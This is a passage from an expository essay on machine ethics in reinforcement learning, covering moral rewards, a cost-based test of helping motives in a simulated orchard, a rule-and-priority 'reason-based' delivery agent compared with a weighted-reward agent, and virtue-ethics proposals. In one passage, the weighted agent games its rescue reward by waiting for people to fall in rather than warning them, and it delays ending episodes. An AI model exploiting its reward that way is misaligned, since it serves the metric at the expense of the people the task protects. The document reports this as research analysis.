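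If the wallet agent has desires, the combined reward is a better guide to them than the individual reward, because it predicts what the agent does. On the simplest version of the theory, returning the wallet would then be good for the agent, because that is what it most wants. But in Worsnip's example, a father who walks through the rain to buy his daughter a hot chocolate does what he cares about most and ends up slightly worse off. If that is possible, an agent can act on its strongest desire and be worse off for it. To measure any such loss, we would have to separate the agent's desires about itself from its desires about the wallet's owner, and training on a summed reward gives us no reason to expect that its desires are divided this way.

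If the agent has no interests, the individual reward measures only how well it does its task. The task usually serves somebody, such as a delivery company, and what is best for the company can still be wrong, so a separate moral reward would still be useful. Knoks and Slavkovik can accept this, because they treat reward as the agent's self-interest only "for illustrative purposes". They would lose the parallel between the agent's own good and morality, but they could replace the agent's good with the user's goal.

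### Helping when it costs more

We often judge people by their motives as well as their acts. Research on charity volunteers found that people think worse of someone who volunteers for selfish reasons, such as impressing a date, than of someone who doesn't volunteer at all. Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, describe this finding and ask how we could test the motives of an artificial agent. We can't rely on asking the agent, and researchers struggle to interpret how a neural network reaches decisions even when they can inspect every number in it.

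Julia Haas of Google DeepMind thinks that assigning value is a basic function of the human mind. In her view, people assign value to both concrete things like food and abstract ones like justice, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How the evaluative nature of the mind might help in designing moral AI*. If human morality depends on assigning value, agents that learn from rewards may be able to learn some morality. This is a hypothesis, and it would need a test of whether the agents had actually learned it.

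The test Mao and colleagues propose comes from animal research. Experimenters make an animal respond 2 times for a reward, then 4, then 8, then 16, and measure its motivation by when it gives up. An agent that helps for a moral reason should likewise be less discouraged than one that helps for some other reason as helping becomes more demanding. Even sincere volunteers stop if their shifts get long enough, so the test compares agents and doesn't require any of them to help without limit.

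An agent could also ignore costs because it is inflexible about everything. Mao and colleagues therefore count one agent as behaving more morally than another only if its moral behaviour declines less as costs rise and it still adapts to costs when nothing moral is at stake.

Mao and colleagues built a simulated orchard for two agents, one tall and one short. The tall agent can pick fruit from trees and shrubs and digest all of it, but it can't tell red fruit from yellow. The short agent can digest only yellow fruit. It can reach only the shrubs, fails 70% of the time when it tries to pick from them, and can't tell a shrub from a tree. The tall agent does well alone, but the short one needs help and has to show which fruit it needs by trying to pick it. The researchers counted an act of help when the short agent tried and failed to take a yellow fruit, the tall agent picked the fruit and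 dropped it, and the short agent ate it.

To make the tall agent give up more when it helps, the researchers put a desert between the red fruit and the yellow. The tall agent can't eat while it crosses. The researchers trained the agents with deserts of various sizes up to 15 and tested them with sizes from 0 to 20, including some the agents had never seen. The agents' networks had a memory but didn't change during the test, so any adjustment to a new desert came from what they had already learned.

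The tall agent's reward was its own reward from fruit minus a penalty for being ahead:

$$r'_{\text{tall}} = r_{\text{tall}} - \beta \max(\tilde r_{\text{tall}} - \tilde r_{\text{short}},\, 0)$$

The marks over the letters show that the penalty uses a running total in which older rewards gradually fade. The number β sets how heavily the tall agent is penalized for being ahead. If its total is 10 and the short agent's is 4, the penalty is 4.5 when β is 0.75 and 1.5 when β is 0.25.

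We can estimate how much help each value of β should produce. Ignore the fading, and suppose that the tall agent stays ahead. If it gives up *c* units of its own reward so that the short agent gains *g*, the gap between them shrinks by *c* + *g*. Helping pays when β(*c* + *g*) is greater than *c*, which means

$$c < \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\, g$$

The table compares this estimate with what the three agents did.

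| Tall agent | β | Most it should give up for each unit the short agent gains | Help given as the desert grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 3 | More than B throughout |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | Less than A |
| C | 0.25 | 0.33 | None once costs rose |

The formula predicts this order, so the experiment mainly confirms that the agents had learned to follow their reward. It also shows that they still did so in deserts larger than any in training, which was not guaranteed.

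Mao and colleagues draw no conclusion about the agents' moral cognition, because they didn't test the second condition. They doubt the agents would have passed. They think the tall agent would probably have behaved much as before if they had removed the short one, so that nothing the tall agent did mattered morally.

Even an agent that meets both conditions may have a selfish motive, because the test measures how strong a motive is, and selfish motives can be strong too. A volunteer who is keen on his date may work longer shifts than one who mildly wants to help. To tell them apart, we have to take away the suspected selfish reward, for example by sending the date to work somewhere else. For agent A, this would mean removing the penalty for being ahead and training it again, and we would expect it to stop helping. But it is hard to say whether this would expose a selfish motive or remove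 a moral one, because the penalty was the only part of its reward that made it care about the other agent.

### Agents that act on reasons

Another approach is to build moral reasons into the agent, so that nobody has to infer them from its behaviour. Knoks and Slavkovik complained that an agent trained on human feedback can justify what it does only by saying that it maximised its reward. *Acting for the Right Reasons* makes a similar complaint about moral rewards, and proposes an agent that works out its obligations from a list of reasons. The method uses a logic by the philosopher John Horty, in five steps:

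1. The agent notes the morally relevant facts about its situation, for example that someone is in the water.
2. Each fact triggers a rule that links it to an obligation, such as rescuing that person.
3. If the agent can't meet two obligations at once, the rule with the higher priority defeats the other. If neither has priority, the agent picks one at random.
4. A filter, called a shield, blocks every action that would breach the remaining obligations.
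5. When the agent gets something wrong, a "moral judge" tells it what it should have done and for what reason, and it adds a new rule or priority.

Dargasz, one of the paper's authors, built the first working version for her master's thesis in 2025. The agent delivers packages across a narrow bridge. It may push people off if it runs into them, and others may fall into the water by accident. If someone is drowning while another person blocks the bridge, the agent has a reason to rescue the first person and a reason not to push the second. In her tests, the judge, which was also a program, taught the agent to put rescue first. The agent can then explain that it hurried across because someone was drowning and that the rescue took priority.

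In this design, Dargasz still used rewards to train one neural network to deliver packages and another to carry out rescues, while a third learned to recognise when a move risked pushing somebody. The reasons determine which network is in control and which moves it may make.

She also objects that a moral reward commits its designer to consequentialism, the view that only consequences make acts right or wrong. This seems too strong. The deontological reward that Tennant and colleagues wrote for the Prisoner's Dilemma penalises defecting against someone who has just cooperated, whatever the payoffs. Her other objection is harder to answer, because a designer who sets a reward for rescues and a penalty for pushing also decides how many rescues make up for one push, perhaps without noticing. If the designer states a priority instead, others can at least see it.

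The reason-based agent performed worse than an agent trained with a weighted reward. Dargasz trained this second agent by the method of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, with a weight that put moral rewards ahead of deliveries. In 1,000 test runs, it rescued all 874 people who fell into the water and pushed nobody off the bridge. The reason-based agent rescued significantly fewer and sometimes pushed people. The weighted agent learned to wait one step for the person on the bridge to move on, which in this environment still left time to reach the drowning person. The reason-based agent rushed across because rescue had priority.

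The weighted agent also learned where one particular person was going to fall in. It put off its delivery, went to that spot and waited. A good lifeguard might do the same, but would also shout a warning. The moral reward was for rescues, so an agent that could have warned people would have lost reward by doing so. In another test, Dargasz placed the weighted agent beside its delivery point while someone was in the water, and it walked around the delivery point to avoid stepping on it. She thinks this was probably because a delivery ended the run, and with it any chance of a rescue. She attributes the behavior to the way the training runs ended, which a designer could change, rather than to weighted rewards in general.

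The reason-based agent did worse when the dangers were random. Dargasz started each of 1,000 runs with one person in the water and another on the bridge. When the agent ran into someone on the bridge, it pushed them off half the time, and the person in the water had a 10% chance of drowning at each step. The agent rescued 761 people and pushed 456 off the bridge. When she raised the chance of drowning to 30%, it rescued only 413 people, fewer than the 450 it pushed off.

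Dargasz argues that its reasoning was still sound because the judge didn't know these probabilities. She also sees an advantage in ignoring them. An agent trained on a weighted sum might suddenly switch from waiting to rushing when the chance of drowning rises from 10% to 11%, a difference with little moral significance. But she accepts that the priority may have to change at some probability, and compares the problem to the charge that strict moral rules can lead to catastrophe. The figures make that charge hard to dismiss, because the fact that somebody was drowning is a relevant reason but doesn't justify a rush that endangers more people than it saves.

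*Acting for the Right Reasons* distinguishes two ways an action can be justified. An action is internally justified if the reasons the agent has support it, and externally justified if the reasons that actually exist support it. Dargasz's design secures internal justification, but external justification depends on the judge, and she admits that it isn't clear who that should be. She warns against simply following public opinion and suggests including ethicists.

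Having the right reason also doesn't guarantee the right behaviour. When Dargasz moved the dangerous spot from the shore to the bridge, the reason-based agent still concluded that it had to rescue the person in the water, but its rescue network sent it to the old spot. It saved only 99 people out of 396. The division into parts made this fault easy to repair. She trained a new rescue network and left the other two alone, whereas the weighted agent needed a new weight, 2.2 instead of 1.95, and complete retraining. On a larger map with three bridges and four people, the program that calculates the weight had not finished after two hours.

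Dargasz says that artificial agents lack genuine motives in the human sense. She calls her agent trustworthy because it reasons reliably and its design forces it to act on its conclusions. We might hesitate to call a person honest if something physically prevented them from stealing. Still, the agent's reasons help explain its actions, as a person's motives do. If we deleted the rule about drowning, the agent would deliver its package and leave people in the water.

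### Lasting dispositions

Ghasemi and Crowley criticise both rules and rewards from a virtue ethics standpoint. They argue that rules tend to fail in ambiguous or unfamiliar situations because designers have to write them in advance, and that an agent can follow rules without developing any lasting habit. This criticism only partly applies to Dargasz's agent, because it learns new rules from feedback. Their objection to rewards, that a single number hides moral trade-offs, also applies to the combined wallet reward.

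Ghasemi and Crowley want to treat a virtue as a disposition of the whole policy that persists when the agent's incentives, partners or surroundings change. Designers could test for it by reversing which actions are rewarded or by replacing the other agents. For example, an agent that learned to return wallets worth 5 might find one worth 20. Keeping it would earn more combined reward, so returning it would be a sign of honesty on their account.

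An agent that returns every wallet regardless of the stakes could have a stable good character, or it could be repeating what it did in training out of habit. Mao and colleagues point out that in animal research, a purposive action stops when its reward loses value, but a habit continues. Like the test for cost insensitivity, the test for virtue therefore needs a control that checks whether the agent adjusts to changed incentives when honesty isn't involved.

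Ghasemi and Crowley propose a research programme but report no experiments. They propose that agents learn virtues by watching others, who need not be perfect examples. They also propose combining several kinds of policy. Strict rules would first block unacceptable actions, and another program would then choose between a virtuous policy and a utilitarian one according to the situation. Finally, they suggest drawing on traditions that machine ethics has neglected, such as the Daoist idea of *wu wei*, which a designer might express by rewarding actions that interfere little and are easy to undo.

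The most concrete method they discuss is affinity-based reinforcement learning, which other researchers developed. The designer describes how often a virtuous agent would take each action, and training maximises

$$J = E[R] - \lambda L$$

where $E[R]$ is the expected reward, $L$ is the average squared difference between the agent's action probabilities and the virtuous ones, and λ sets how much the difference matters. The researchers tried it in a simple role-playing environment inspired by the video game *Papers, Please*. As λ increased, the agent chose the honest action more often, and its behaviour approached the virtuous pattern.

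A larger λ brings the agent closer to the virtuous disposition, but a fixed λ has the same weakness as a fixed weight on a moral reward, because a large enough selfish reward can override it. Suppose an inspector can take a bribe worth 1 or refuse it and get 0, and a virtuous inspector would refuse 90% of the time. If the agent refuses with probability *p*, then *J* is (1 − *p*) − λ(*p* − 0.9)², which is highest when *p* is 0.9 − 1/(2λ). With λ at 1 the agent refuses 40% of bribes, and with λ at 5 it refuses 80%. But if bribes are worth 10 and we train the agent again with λ still at 5, the best policy is never to refuse.

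Ghasemi and Crowley similarly question their own programme, asking whether any of these methods can avoid turning all ethical guidance back into a single number. They suggest that if none can, the problem may lie in standard reinforcement learning itself.
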